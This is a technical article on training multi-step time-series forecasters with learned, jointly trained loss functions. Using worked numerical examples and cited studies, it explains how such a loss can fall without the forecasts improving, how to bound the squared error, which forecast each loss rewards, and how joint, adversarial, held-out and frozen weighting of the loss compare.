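# Training a forecaster together with a learned loss: when the loss stops measuring forecast accuracy, and how to tell

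## Forecasters, training losses and the error that matters

Time-series forecasting uses a quantity's recorded past to predict its future values, such as a city's electricity demand over the next day or the wind speed at a turbine over the next few hours. A multi-step forecaster predicts several future values together instead of only the next one. Most recent multi-step forecasters are neural networks. Training adjusts their parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the forecasts on past data are from what actually happened.

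The loss is usually a fixed formula. Some recent designs give it parameters of its own and train them together with the forecaster to minimize the loss. A loss trained this way can fall because the forecasts improved or, unlike a fixed loss, because the way it measures them changed.

### A small forecast and its error

Suppose a building's meter showed 20, 22, 25 and 23 kilowatts over the last four hours, and we want to forecast the next three. The four known readings are the history window, and the next three hours are the horizon. The backbone is the model that uses the history window to forecast the horizon. Here are two possible forecasts, along with the actual readings.

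| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 24 | 27 | 30 | | |
| Forecast A | 23 | 27 | 26 | | |
| Error of A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.67 | 1.67 |
| Forecast B | 22 | 25 | 28 | | |
| Error of B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The forecast error is the list of differences, observed minus predicted, one for each hour of the horizon. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences, so A scores (1 + 0 + 16)/3 = 5.67. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the differences without their signs, so A scores (1 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.67.

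The two measures rank the forecasts differently. B has the lower MSE because squaring turns A's one large miss into 16, while A has the lower MAE. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that the best forecast under MSE is the mean of the possible outcomes and the best under MAE is their median, and that these differ when the outcomes are skewed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting MSE where large errors do disproportionately more harm and MAE where they don't.

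It's less clear how much the choice matters for training. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that compare methods by MAE but train their own method on absolute error and all the others on squared error. They also cite experiments in which training on a different measure from the one used for evaluation made no significant difference to final accuracy. How much it helps to match the two measures probably depends on the data.

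Both are fixed metrics with no trainable parts. Someone picks one before training starts, and it scores a given forecast error the same way throughout training.

### Training, and three stretches of data

Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each backbone parameter would change the loss, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times, over batches of history windows whose futures are known. *Loss Functions in Deep Learning* (Elharrouss, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gradient of the loss directs these updates, while its value is used to measure how well the model is doing. When the loss is fixed, there is no need to distinguish these two uses.

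A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, since a large network can partly memorise what it trained on. Practitioners therefore divide the series chronologically into three stretches. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (Sun, Wu and Boning, 2025) uses a typical division, with the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. Gradient descent uses the training stretch to set the parameters. Practitioners use the validation stretch to choose the length of the history window, which of several models to keep and when to stop training. They use the test stretch to estimate how well the finished model will do on data that played no part in making it.

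The order matters because neighbouring hours resemble each other. A random split would put nine o'clock in training and ten o'clock in the test, making the test too easy. Information can also leak across a chronological boundary, for instance when someone smooths or rescales the whole series, or cuts it into overlapping windows, before splitting it. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measured the effect of cutting the windows before the split. It changed the root of the MSE by 0.16% with a two-way split and by 3.68% with ten-fold cross-validation, where ten different stretches take turns as the held-out data. Both changes are small, but published gains in forecasting are often no larger.

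A single validation period may also be a poor guide for choosing a model. Sun and colleagues give the example of an influenza model due to go into use in January 2021. If 2020 is the only validation year, the choice of model depends on a very unusual year. They prefer to split the pre-test data into consecutive blocks and validate on each block in turn, training only on the blocks before it. They concede that most people find this too demanding.

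### Why people replace MSE in training

MSE is the default, and there are several complaints against it. They sound alike, but they don't all promise the same thing.

MSE treats the hours of the horizon as unrelated. For example, the error lists (2, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 2) both have an MSE of 4. But if errors in neighbouring hours tend to go the same way, the first list is a single mistake, a forecast that is too low throughout, while the second is a much more unusual pattern. Statisticians account for this by weighting the errors with the inverse of their covariance matrix, the table of how errors at different hours vary together. With a variance of 1 at each hour and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the first list scores 6 and the second 22. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that MSE is the special case in which all the correlations are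 zero and all the variances are equal.

In real data, future steps are correlated with one another and have unequal variances. *Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* (2025) examined ECL, a standard set of electricity-consumption records, over a horizon of 96 steps. Even after controlling for the history window, more than 61.4% of the correlations between different future steps exceeded 0.1, and the variances differed considerably from step to step.

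Another complaint is that a single uniform error measure works badly for series whose channels, the quantities recorded in parallel, behave differently. Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CP Loss*, using the example of jumpy wind speed and slow-moving air pressure, and propose a learned filter for each channel. Standard practice already handles differences of scale by rescaling each channel using its training data, but differences of noise remain. The gradient of a squared error grows in proportion to the error, so the noisiest observations have the largest effect on the parameters, and much of that effect is due to chance. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) analyzes this problem for a series that alternates between calm and volatile periods. The MSE estimate of the mean is still correct on average, but it is less precise than it could be because the volatile periods dominate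 the updates.

Wang and colleagues call MSE "biased" when future steps are correlated, meaning that its value differs from that of the proper likelihood. This doesn't imply that forecasts trained on MSE are systematically too high or too low. With unlimited data and a flexible enough backbone, MSE and the covariance-weighted loss lead to the same forecast, the mean of the possible futures. The argument for reweighting is that real samples are limited, and a better-weighted loss should use them more efficiently. If so, training with it should lower MSE on new data.

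The complaint about smoothness is different. Meteorologists speak of a double penalty: a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place pays once for the storm it missed and again for the storm it invented, so a forecast with hardly any storm can score better. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation. Let the target vary with standard deviation 1, let the forecast vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the correlation between them be $\rho$. The expected MSE is

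$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma = \rho$. Take $\rho = 0.6$. A forecast with realistic swings ($\sigma = 1$) has an expected MSE of 0.80. Shrinking every swing by 40% brings this down to 0.64, with no better idea of what is coming. The same thing happens in full-sized weather models. *FastNet* (2025) reports that its MSE-trained version blurs fine detail, and more so the further ahead it forecasts. When Subich and colleagues retrained the GraphCast weather model with a loss that removes the incentive to shrink, its effective resolution, roughly the finest detail it renders realistically, went from 1,250 km to 160 km.

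But the smooth forecast has the lower MSE, so smoothness alone is no reason to change the loss if MSE is the fixed metric. Someone who wants sharp forecasts has good reason to train on something else, but should expect a higher MSE.

### A loss with parameters of its own

None of this requires a learned loss. Subich and colleagues used a loss with no trainable parameters on GraphCast, and only five of the 24 losses that Wang and colleagues tabulate have any. The argument for learning the loss is that the right weighting differs between datasets and nobody knows it beforehand. For example, the record contains only one future for each history window, which is far too little to estimate the true covariance of that window's possible futures.

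So the designer adds a learned loss module, a trainable filter, set of weights, matrix or encoder that sits inside the loss during training and gets thrown away afterwards. The simplest way to train it is joint training:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; L_\phi\big(Y,\; g_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the history window and $Y$ contains the values that followed it. The backbone $g$ has parameters $\theta$, and its forecast is $g_\theta(X)$. $L$ is the loss, and $\phi$ are the parameters of the loss module. In practice, $L$ is averaged over all the training windows. Ordinary training uses the same expression with $\phi$ held fixed.

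The problem is that training also minimizes the loss over $\phi$. Forecast A has errors of 1, 0 and 4. Suppose its loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors, with three trainable weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. With equal weights, the loss is 5.67. Gradient descent reduces the weight on hour 3 the most, because the squared error there is 16, and increases the weight on hour 2, where it is zero. Eventually all the weight is on hour 2 and the loss is 0, but the forecast for hour 3 is still 26 against an observed 30. Because hour 3 now has no weight, its error contributes no gradient to the backbone, which stops learning about the hour it gets most wrong.

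This problem also arises outside toy examples. Barron's *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2017) introduced a loss with an adjustable shape parameter $\alpha$, which sets how heavily large errors count. At $\alpha = 2$ the loss is half the squared error, so with the scale set to 1 an error of 4 gives a loss of 8. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the loss for the same error falls to just under 1. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Solutions* (2023) points out that naively minimising this loss over both $\alpha$ and the quantities being estimated can produce an $\alpha$ that shrinks the weight of every error and leaves the estimates unchanged. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by differentiating the loss with respect to $\alpha$, and calls the direct approach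 ill-posed. Barron had instead trained neural networks on a likelihood built from the loss, which includes an extra term that depends on $\alpha$.

A jointly trained loss can still be useful. The minimization also runs over the backbone's parameters, and in many runs both sets of parameters will change and the forecasts will improve. But $\phi$ can lower $L$ without any change in the forecasts, so when is a falling $L$ still evidence that the forecasts are getting better?

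### Training loss, selection score, reported error

Three numbers come out of such a project, and people easily mistake one for another.

The training loss is $L_\phi$ on the training stretch, with $\phi$ as it stands at that moment. Its job is to supply gradients.

The selection score is computed on the validation stretch and used to choose which checkpoint to keep, a checkpoint being a copy of the backbone saved at some point in training. Under joint training, $L_\phi$ is unsafe as the selection score because each checkpoint is scored with a different version of the loss. Suppose an early checkpoint produces forecast B on the validation data while the three weights are still equal, for a score of 4. A later one produces forecast A when the weights have become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for a score of 0.1 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.7. The later checkpoint would be selected, even though its MSE is 5.67 and the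 earlier one's is 4. Scoring every checkpoint with the fixed metric avoids this. The score is then a true held-out error, provided that the validation data trained neither the backbone nor the loss module.

The reported error is the fixed metric computed on the test stretch for the one selected model. It must be separate from the selection score, even when both use the same metric, because the model that scores best among many on one stretch of data does so partly by luck. The same problem arises when choices are made on the test data. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that choosing architecture, features or thresholds based on test performance can inflate reported skill, even when no model was trained on the test set.

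Sun and colleagues measured how much tuning on test error can change a comparison. They compared three forecasters, tuning only the length of the history window, first by test error (which they call "peeking" and describe as common in the literature) and then by validation error. The largest effect came on ETTh1, hourly records from an electricity transformer, at a horizon of 720 hours and with four window lengths to choose from. The test MSE of DUET, a recent and elaborate model, rose 16%, from 0.4503 with peeking to 0.5232 without it. iTransformer's rose from 0.5163 to 0.7331, while their own simple network stayed at 0.4355. Across all 28 combinations of dataset and horizon, the shift was much smaller, with DUET's error going from 1.1% above the simple network's to 2.8% above. That is still enough to change the interpretation of a close comparison, and it came from tuning a single setting.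 A learned loss module adds several more settings to tune, such as its size, learning rate and starting values.

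## Working out what error a learned loss measures

At any moment in training, the parameters of a loss module have specific values. With those values held fixed, the loss is a function of the forecast error $e$, and its formula is enough to work out, without a training run, which errors it weights heavily, which it barely weights, and which forecast minimizes it.

### Quadratic losses

The easiest case to analyze, and a common one, is the quadratic loss

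$$L = e^\top A\,e = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,e_i e_j .$$

$A$ is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each step of the horizon, and $L$ is never negative. Several familiar losses have this form.

| Loss, with the module held fixed | $A$ | Errors that cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| MSE over $T$ steps | $I/T$ | none |
| Squared errors with a weight $w_t$ for each step | diagonal, with entries $w_t$ | any error at a step with zero weight |
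| Squared error after a linear filter $F$ | $F^\top F$ | any error that $F$ turns into zero |
| Squared errors weighted by the inverse covariance | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | none |

Some filters have no effect on the loss. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) points out that a Fourier transform, scaled in the standard way, preserves squared distances, so MSE computed on the transformed values equals MSE computed on the original values.

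To find the forecast that minimizes a quadratic loss, let $m$ be the mean of the possible futures given the history window, $\Sigma$ their covariance and $f$ the forecast. Write the error as $Y - f = (Y - m) + (m - f)$ and expand. The cross terms average to zero because $Y - m$ does, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^\top A\,(Y-f)\big] = \operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma) + (m-f)^\top A\,(m-f).$$

The first term is the expected loss from noise, which the forecast can't change. The second is zero when $f = m$. If $A$ has full rank, meaning that every nonzero error gives a positive loss, then $m$ is the only minimizer. So a backbone that can represent any function, trained on enough data, approaches the same forecast under any full-rank quadratic loss as under MSE. This still holds if the module computes $A$ from the history window, because the argument is conditional on that window.

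But the first term is constant only while $A$ is fixed. If the module halves $A$, it halves the noise's contribution to the loss, so the loss falls with no change in the forecast. The module can lower the loss this way even when the forecast is perfect, because the noise remains.

If $A$ lacks full rank, the loss does not penalize the backbone's errors in any direction that $A$ maps to zero. For example, $A$ could be a filter that computes the change from each hour to the next. Forecast B for the building's meter missed by 2, 2 and 2 kilowatts. The differences between those errors are zero, so its loss is zero, and it would still be zero if B were 200 kilowatts too low throughout. Forecast A missed by 1, 0 and 4 kilowatts, so the differences are −1 and 4, and its loss is 1 + 16 = 17. This loss gives the backbone no gradient for the overall level of the forecast, so that level depends on the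 network's starting values and structure.

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) encountered a blind direction of this kind with real data in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. They forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks and trained some models only on the correlation between predicted and actual returns across the stocks. Multiplying every forecast by ten doesn't change this correlation. The models ranked the stocks better, but the spread of their forecasts was more than 20 times that of the actual returns. Adding a squared-error term to the loss brought the scale back under control.

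*Time-o1* (2025) also pairs a partial loss with a complete one. It transforms the future values into uncorrelated components and sums the absolute errors on only those with the largest variance. It then adds a share of MSE, which also counts errors in the dropped components. On the Weather dataset, plain MSE training gave a test MSE of 0.2486, an even mix gave 0.2432, and removing the MSE term gave 0.2753. On ETTh2, another set of electricity-transformer records, the loss without the MSE term was the best of those tried (0.3606 against 0.3766 for plain MSE). Ignoring the dropped components is a plausible cause of the worse result on Weather, though the experiment doesn't isolate it, and the ETTh2 result shows that ignoring them evidently isn't always harmful.

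### What a falling loss guarantees

If $A$ has full rank, we know where an unrestricted backbone would end up with unlimited data. To predict the result of a real run that stops partway, we also need to know how unevenly $A$ weights different errors.

A symmetric $A$ comes with a set of perpendicular error patterns, as many as there are steps in the horizon. An error that follows one of these patterns costs its sum of squares times a fixed factor, which is the eigenvalue for that pattern. If all the eigenvalues lie between $a > 0$ and $b$, then for any error

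$$a\,\lVert e\rVert^2 \le L \le b\,\lVert e\rVert^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{L}{b} \le \lVert e\rVert^2 \le \frac{L}{a},$$

where $\lVert e\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared errors, or MSE times the number of steps. The same bounds hold for averages over many windows.

The covariance-weighted loss from the earlier three-hour example, with correlations of 0.5, has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$. It multiplies the sum of squares by 0.5 when all three hours have the same error, and by 2 when the errors sum to zero. Suppose the errors are (2, −2, 0) at one checkpoint and (3, 3, 3) at a later one. The loss falls from 16 to 13.5 while the sum of squares rises from 8 to 27, even though $A$ has not drifted and is exactly the matrix in the likelihood.

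The squared error is certain to have fallen only if the learned loss has fallen by more than a factor of four. Before the fall, the sum of squares was at least $L_{\text{old}}/2$, and afterwards it is at most $L_{\text{new}}/0.5$. The second bound is below the first only when $L_{\text{new}} < L_{\text{old}}/4$. In general, the loss must fall by more than a factor of $b/a$. For MSE this factor is 1, so any fall in the loss guarantees a fall in squared error.

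The example above is a worst case. If every error shrinks in the same proportion, any fall in the loss is a real improvement, and most runs are probably closer to that than to the worst case. But you can't tell from the loss curve alone which kind of run you have.

The same reasoning covers an $A$ that changes between checkpoints. Let its eigenvalues lie between $a_1$ and $b_1$ at the first checkpoint and between $a_2$ and $b_2$ at the second. The squared error has certainly fallen only if

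$$L_2 < \frac{a_2}{b_1}\,L_1 .$$

Suppose the range was initially 0.5 to 2, and the module has since shrunk $A$ tenfold, to a range of 0.05 to 0.2. The loss must now have fallen fortyfold for the guarantee to hold, because shrinking $A$ lowers the loss tenfold by itself. If $a_2$ has reached zero, no fall in the loss is large enough.

A designer can use this in advance by building the module so that every eigenvalue of $A$ stays between $a$ and $b$ for the whole run, with $a$ positive. If the learned loss then falls by a factor of $b/a$ between any two checkpoints, the squared error cannot have risen, however the module changed between them. Keeping $A$ at full rank is a weaker condition. *Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models*, which learns its matrix using held-back data, builds the covariance $\Sigma$ as a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal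 times its own transpose. That keeps $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ at full rank, but it sets no upper bound on the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, so the eigenvalues of $A$ can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Which forecast each loss rewards

Changing the module can change which forecast is best. Quadratic losses are unusual in that changing $A$ does not have this effect.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains in detail the standard concept, consistency. A loss is consistent for a feature of the outcome distribution, such as its mean, if forecasting that feature gives the lowest expected loss, whatever the distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast gives a higher expected loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

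Gneiting shows with a simulation that the choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. They forecast a volatile asset value whose distribution has a long upper tail. One knows the true process and always gives the correct mean, while the other, the "pessimist", forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the first has an average squared error of 5.07, against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The median of this distribution is only 0.455 times its mean, so the correct mean is a poor forecast under absolute error. Someone who knew the process and gave the median instead would have an average absolute error of 0.86.

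The losses that are consistent for the mean form a known family, the Bregman functions, as *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) restates. Each has the form

$$S(f,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(f) - \nabla\phi(f)^\top (y-f)$$

for some convex function $\phi$. Choosing $\phi(y) = y^\top A y$ gives the quadratic loss. Gneiting notes that for a single value, squared error is the only member of the family, up to scale, that depends on the error alone. So a module that learns the shape of the penalty, like Barron's adjustable $\alpha$, generally stops aiming at the mean as soon as it leaves the squared-error setting. The exception is when the outcomes have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, where mean and median coincide and most reasonable penalties agree.

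Weights can also move the target, depending on what the module computes them from. Weights based on the history window are harmless in this respect. If they depend on the observed future value, Gneiting shows that squared error with weight $w(y)$ is consistent for

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\,w(Y)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]}$$

instead of the mean. Suppose demand will be 10 or 30 with equal probability. Plain squared error rewards a forecast of 20. With $w(y) = y$, which sounds like a sensible way to stress high demand, the best forecast is 25. With $w(y) = 1/y^2$, which gives squared percentage error, it is 12. A module that takes the observed future as an input and outputs weights can therefore bias the forecasts, in the ordinary sense of too high or too low, without ignoring any error.

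Several designs apply a filter $F$ to the forecast error $e$ and sum the absolute values of the outputs, $\sum_k |(Fe)_k|$. The expected value of each term is smallest when the filtered forecast equals the median of the corresponding filtered outcome. If $F$ is invertible, the best forecast matches all these medians at once. This forecast depends on the filter, and it is generally neither the mean nor the hour-by-hour median, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

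In a two-hour example, demand in each hour is independently 0 with probability 0.7 or 10 with probability 0.3. The mean forecast is (3, 3) and the median forecast is (0, 0). Suppose the filter outputs the sum and difference of the two hours. The sum is 0 with probability 0.49, 10 with probability 0.42 and 20 with probability 0.09, so its median is 10. The median of the difference is 0. The forecast that matches both medians is (5, 5), which is above both the mean and median forecasts. If training gradually changes the filter from passing the hours through unchanged to outputting their sum and difference, the best forecast under absolute error moves from (0, 0) to (5, 5) even though the data don't change. Under squared error, it would stay at (3, 3).

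The problem disappears when outcomes are symmetric, because the filtered medians then equal the filtered means. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series*, which trains on weighted absolute errors of Fourier components, relies on this symmetry in its appendix. It shows that positive weights on the components don't change the optimum, and that minimizing absolute error gives the median, which equals the true signal when the noise is symmetric. Electricity demand, rainfall and sales are often skewed, so a designer who wants to forecast their means should apply a squared error after the filter or check the forecasts for bias.

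Wan and colleagues worked out on paper what 18 published training objectives identify. The objectives are for time-series foundation models, which are large forecasters pre-trained on many datasets. Six identify the mean, six identify the median and other quantiles, and six fit a whole distribution from which a user can read any of these. None contains a term that depends on two series together, so none directly scores the relation between series, which a user needs to predict, for example, which stock will do best.

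Two losses can have the same ideal forecast but rank imperfect forecasts differently. MSE and the covariance-weighted loss both reward the mean, yet they ranked the errors (2, −2, 0) and (3, 3, 3) in opposite orders. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) states that all the losses consistent for a given feature are guaranteed to rank two forecasters the same way only if both forecasts are correctly specified and one forecaster's information includes the other's. Real backbones rarely meet these conditions, so the choice of $A$ matters for an imperfect model even though it doesn't change the ideal forecast.

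### A fixed loss on the wrong target

Ciang, Hong and Chen (2026), in *Least Squares for Time Series Forecasting*, give an example small enough to solve exactly. They simulate two independent series, $s$ and $u$. Each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise of variance 1. The model observes four channels, $(s, u, u, u)$, but accuracy is judged only on the forecast of $s$.

The model must compress the four channels into a single number before forecasting, as a rank-1 map does. We can train it on the error in $s$. Or we can train it on the squared error of the whole next vector, then freeze the compression and fit a forecast of $s$ from the compressed number. Methods that learn to predict a latent representation and attach a forecasting head afterwards work the second way.

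| Training loss | Rank | MSE on $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error in $s$ | 1 | 0.9921 |
| Error in all four channels | 1 | 2.7938 |
| Error in all four channels | 2 | 0.9921 |
| No model: always predict the average of $s$ | | 2.7940 |

With the whole-vector loss, the rank-1 model put 0.9998 of its weight on $u$, and its forecast of $s$ was no better than predicting the average. Each series has a variance of about 2.78, of which 1.78 is predictable from the previous value. Failing to forecast $s$ therefore adds 1.78 to the whole-vector loss, while failing to forecast $u$ adds three times that, 5.33, because $u$ occupies three channels. A rank-1 model can forecast only one of them, so it minimizes the loss by forecasting $u$.

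This loss is fixed and has no trainable parts, so a loss can fail to match its purpose without drifting. Because $A$ is the identity on the four channels, error in any direction raises the loss, and an unrestricted model would forecast all four channels correctly. The damage comes from combining a restricted model with a loss that weights $u$ three times as heavily as $s$. Allowing the model a second dimension repairs it completely, as does training on $s$ from the start. If all four channels counted in the final evaluation, the whole-vector loss would be the right one.

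The example is linear and synthetic, and real backbones have far more than one dimension. Ciang and colleagues argue that a nonlinear encoder changes the features, but a head attached later can still use only what the encoder kept. Their calculation can't show how often a large network runs short of capacity in this way, which has to be tested empirically. The practical lesson for anyone designing a loss module is to count how many times each quantity enters the loss, because duplicate sensors, overlapping patches and highly correlated channels all act as extra weight.

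Their simulation also has a milder mismatch. The model fitted to one-step errors has an MSE of 0.992 one step ahead but 2.700 eight steps ahead, where it must use its own forecasts as inputs. Minimizing the one-step loss still gives almost exactly the right model here, but that loss is the wrong number to report for an eight-step forecast.

### Is MSE itself the biased loss?

So far the standard for judging a learned loss has been squared error on the original values. Several recent papers argue that this standard is faulty. *Time-o1* has a theorem that MSE is "biased" whenever future steps are correlated, and *DistDF* (2025) and *Deep Time-series Forecasting Needs Kernelized Moment Balancing* (2026) state versions of the same result. On this view, judging a new loss by its effect on MSE means judging it by the measure it is meant to replace.

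As in the survey by Wang and colleagues, "biased" means only that MSE and the likelihood have different values. Both losses have a full-rank $A$, so both are minimized at $m$.

*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* defines the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the future values and the product of their separate distributions, which measures how far apart the two are. It argues that this bias limits the best performance attainable with any point-wise loss, meaning one that scores each time step separately. But the definition doesn't involve a forecast, only how strongly the values in a series depend on one another. However strong that dependence is, no forecast has a lower expected MSE than $m$, the target of MSE training.

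The series $s$ makes a good test. For a window of eight steps, the paper's formula gives a bias of about 3.6 nats (natural-log units of information). Ciang and colleagues also fitted separate least-squares forecasts of $s$ at several distances, as MSE training does for a linear multi-step forecaster. At eight steps, they got a coefficient of 0.185, while the correct value is $0.8^8 = 0.168$. This error adds less than 0.001 to an MSE of about 2.7, even though the supposed bias is large.

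The paper's experiment compares trained networks with the best possible linear forecast as the predictable part of a series grows. The ratio of the networks' error to that forecast's error rises sharply. But the noise stays fixed while the signal grows, so any network whose approximation error scales with the signal would show the same rise.

The practical results are more convincing, and they show that training on a loss other than MSE can lower MSE on new data, as the argument from limited samples predicts. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* replaced MSE with its own loss in five backbones on six datasets, and results improved in 55 of 60 comparisons. With the iTransformer backbone, average test MSE fell by 5.2% and MAE by 5.0% across 11 datasets. *Time-o1* lowered the Fredformer model's test MSE on ETTh1 from 0.447 to 0.431.

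It's less clear that removing the "bias" is what helps. *Time-o1* also tests a random projection, which doesn't decorrelate anything. This version achieved roughly half of the full method's MSE improvement on three of four datasets and did slightly worse than plain MSE training on the fourth. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps the switch to absolute error. The method in *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* ranked first 31 times out of 44 on MAE but only 17 times on MSE, as expected from a loss minimized by predicting the median.

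The baselines may also be weak. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) compared training losses on 41 tabular datasets, not time series, and found that most alternatives did not consistently beat a carefully tuned MSE. Quantile loss did, reducing root mean squared error by a median of 0.67%, but keeping MSE and changing only the optimizer reduced it by 1.50%.

We can resolve most of the dispute by separating the choice of training loss from the choice of reporting metric. The training loss is a tool for producing a good backbone, so it should be judged only by how good the backbone is, and it doesn't have to be MSE. The reporting metric defines what counts as good, and it should follow from how people will use the forecasts. Critics of MSE accept this in practice, since *Time-o1* and *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* both report their gains in MSE and MAE. Those results would not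 support their methods if a lower test MSE were not evidence of better forecasts.

Someone may still have good reason to report another metric, for instance because errors that persist for hours matter more than errors that cancel out. They should then write down that metric, with its matrix or weights as fixed numbers, before training starts. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) requires the same of any loss used to rank models, because changing the loss can reverse the ranking. A matrix that was still being trained when the forecasts were made can't define the reported metric, even if it worked well as a training loss.

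## Choosing the signal that trains the loss

Joint training adjusts the loss module's parameters to lower the training loss. A designer can instead adjust them to raise that loss, adjust them based on how well the trained backbone forecasts other data, or fix them before training starts. This choice largely determines whether the loss can drift away from measuring forecast accuracy.

### Four ways to set two weights

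Suppose a backbone forecasts two channels, with an MSE of 1 on the easy channel and 4 on the hard one. The fixed metric is the plain average, 2.5. The training loss is a weighted average,

$$L = w \cdot 1 + (1-w)\cdot 4 = 4 - 3w,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the easy channel and starts at 0.5.

Under joint training, $w$ rises to 1, much as the weights shifted in the earlier three-hour example. The loss falls to 1, while the plain average stays at 2.5. A softmax over two trainable scores is a common way to keep the weights positive and summing to one. With that setup, a learning rate of 0.1 and unchanged forecasts, $w$ reaches 0.89 and the loss falls to 1.33 after only 20 steps. By then the hard channel has less than a quarter of its original influence on the backbone.

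Joint training is attractive because it needs no extra data and little extra computation, since one backward pass gives the gradients for both the backbone and the weights. Moving weight off the hard channel is sometimes right, too. If that channel's error of 4 is all noise, the backbone may learn better without it. But joint training would remove the weight in exactly the same way if the backbone could halve that error with more training, because the gradient for $w$ depends only on how large the errors are now. Designers therefore usually add a penalty on low weights, such as a logarithmic one.

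Adversarial weighting still trains the backbone to lower $L$, but it trains the weights to raise it, so $w$ goes to 0 and the loss becomes 4. The backbone then reduces its error on the hard channel until that channel is no longer the worse one. The weights need a fixed sum or some other limit, since otherwise they could raise the loss without bound just by growing.

This loss can't make the forecasts look better than they are. Once the weights have fully adjusted, $L$ is the larger of the two errors, which is at least their plain average and at most twice it, so a loss of 4 means an average between 2 and 4. Under joint training, $L$ ends up as the smaller error, so a loss of 1 means only that the average is at least 1.

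Noise is the main problem for adversarial weighting. If noise keeps the hard channel's error at 4, all the weight stays on that channel and the easy channel gets no gradient. The easy channel's error could then rise from 1 to 4, and the plain average from 2.5 to 4, without changing the loss. Even without noise, this loss is lower for errors of 3 and 3 than for errors of 1 and 4, although the average is higher. That ranking suits someone who depends on the worst channel, but then the worst channel's error should also be the fixed metric. The weights may also swing back and forth as the channel with the larger error changes.

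A held-out objective changes the weights only if the resulting forecasts improve. Suppose we train the backbone with $w = 0.4$ and then measure its errors on held-out data. If the errors are 1.1 and 3.5, the plain average has fallen to 2.3 and we keep the change. If the hard channel is all noise, we might get 1.1 and 4, for an average of 2.55, and we restore the old weights. Of the four arrangements, only this one can distinguish noise from something the backbone hasn't learned yet, because it checks how the new weights affect the forecasts. Bilevel training approximates these trials with gradients.

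The fixed metric provides most of the protection. If we scored the held-back data with $L$ and chose the weights to minimize it, $w$ would still go to 1, because the easy channel is also easier to forecast on new data.

A held-out objective requires repeated or approximate retraining and takes data away from training the backbone. Its signal is also noisy, so a drop in average held-out error from 2.5 to 2.3 may be luck. A loss module with many parameters can overfit the held-out stretch, lowering the average error there and nowhere else, so the final comparison needs a separate stretch of data.

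With a frozen loss, $w$ stays at 0.5 and the loss stays at 2.5 until the forecasts change. A frozen loss adds no compute to training and can't drift. It can still be wrong from the start, for example if someone freezes $w$ at 1, but anyone who reads the formula can see that before training.

| What sets the weights | Final $w$ | Resulting score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 | 1 | Ignores whatever the backbone forecasts badly |
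| Adversarial weighting | 0 | 4 | Spends training on noise |
| Fixed metric on held-back data | Depends on which forecasts improve | 2.5 until they do | Overfits the held-back data |
| Frozen before training | 0.5 | 2.5 | Poor choice of weights |

### Freezing a loss after fitting it to the data

A frozen loss can still adapt to the dataset, but FreDF does not. It compares forecasts and observations after a Fourier transform that is the same for every dataset. *Time-o1* points out that this transform leaves some correlation between the components at real horizons, because they become uncorrelated only as the horizon grows without limit.

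*Time-o1* instead computes its transform from the observed future values. It finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise lengthening it would increase the variance without limit. The scale therefore has to be fixed even though the forecasts aren't used to compute the transform.

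This provides a measure fitted to the dataset, which is part of what people want from a learned loss, without letting the backbone's errors change that measure. However, it can't adapt to whatever a particular backbone predicts poorly. Someone still has to choose how many components to keep and how much MSE to mix in.

*RI-Loss* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls its loss "learnable", but the loss is frozen, because its settings are constants and gradient descent trains only the backbone. The loss is MSE plus 10 times a term that falls as the forecast errors become more statistically dependent on a random noise series. Training with it beat training with MSE in 133 of 160 comparisons across five backbones and eight datasets.

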